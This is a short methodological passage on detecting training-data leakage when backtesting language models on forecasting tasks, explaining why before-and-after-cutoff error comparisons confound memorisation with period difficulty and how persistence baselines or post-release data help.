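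A common way to check for leakage is to compare a model's scores from before and after the date on which its training data ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of contamination at that boundary for GPT-5.5. But the comparison alone cannot separate leakage from skill, as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out. Suppose a model's error is 8 before the date and 10 after it. The model may have remembered some answers, or the later months may have been harder to predict. If the later months were easier, a model that remembered the earlier answers could have an error of 8 in both periods and show no sign of leakage.

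Scoring a persistence forecast on the same two periods shows roughly how much they differ in difficulty, though a period can be hard for persistence and easy for a better model. The developer could settle the question by publishing the training data or its exact end date. If the developer publishes neither, the test has to use values that did not exist when the model came out.
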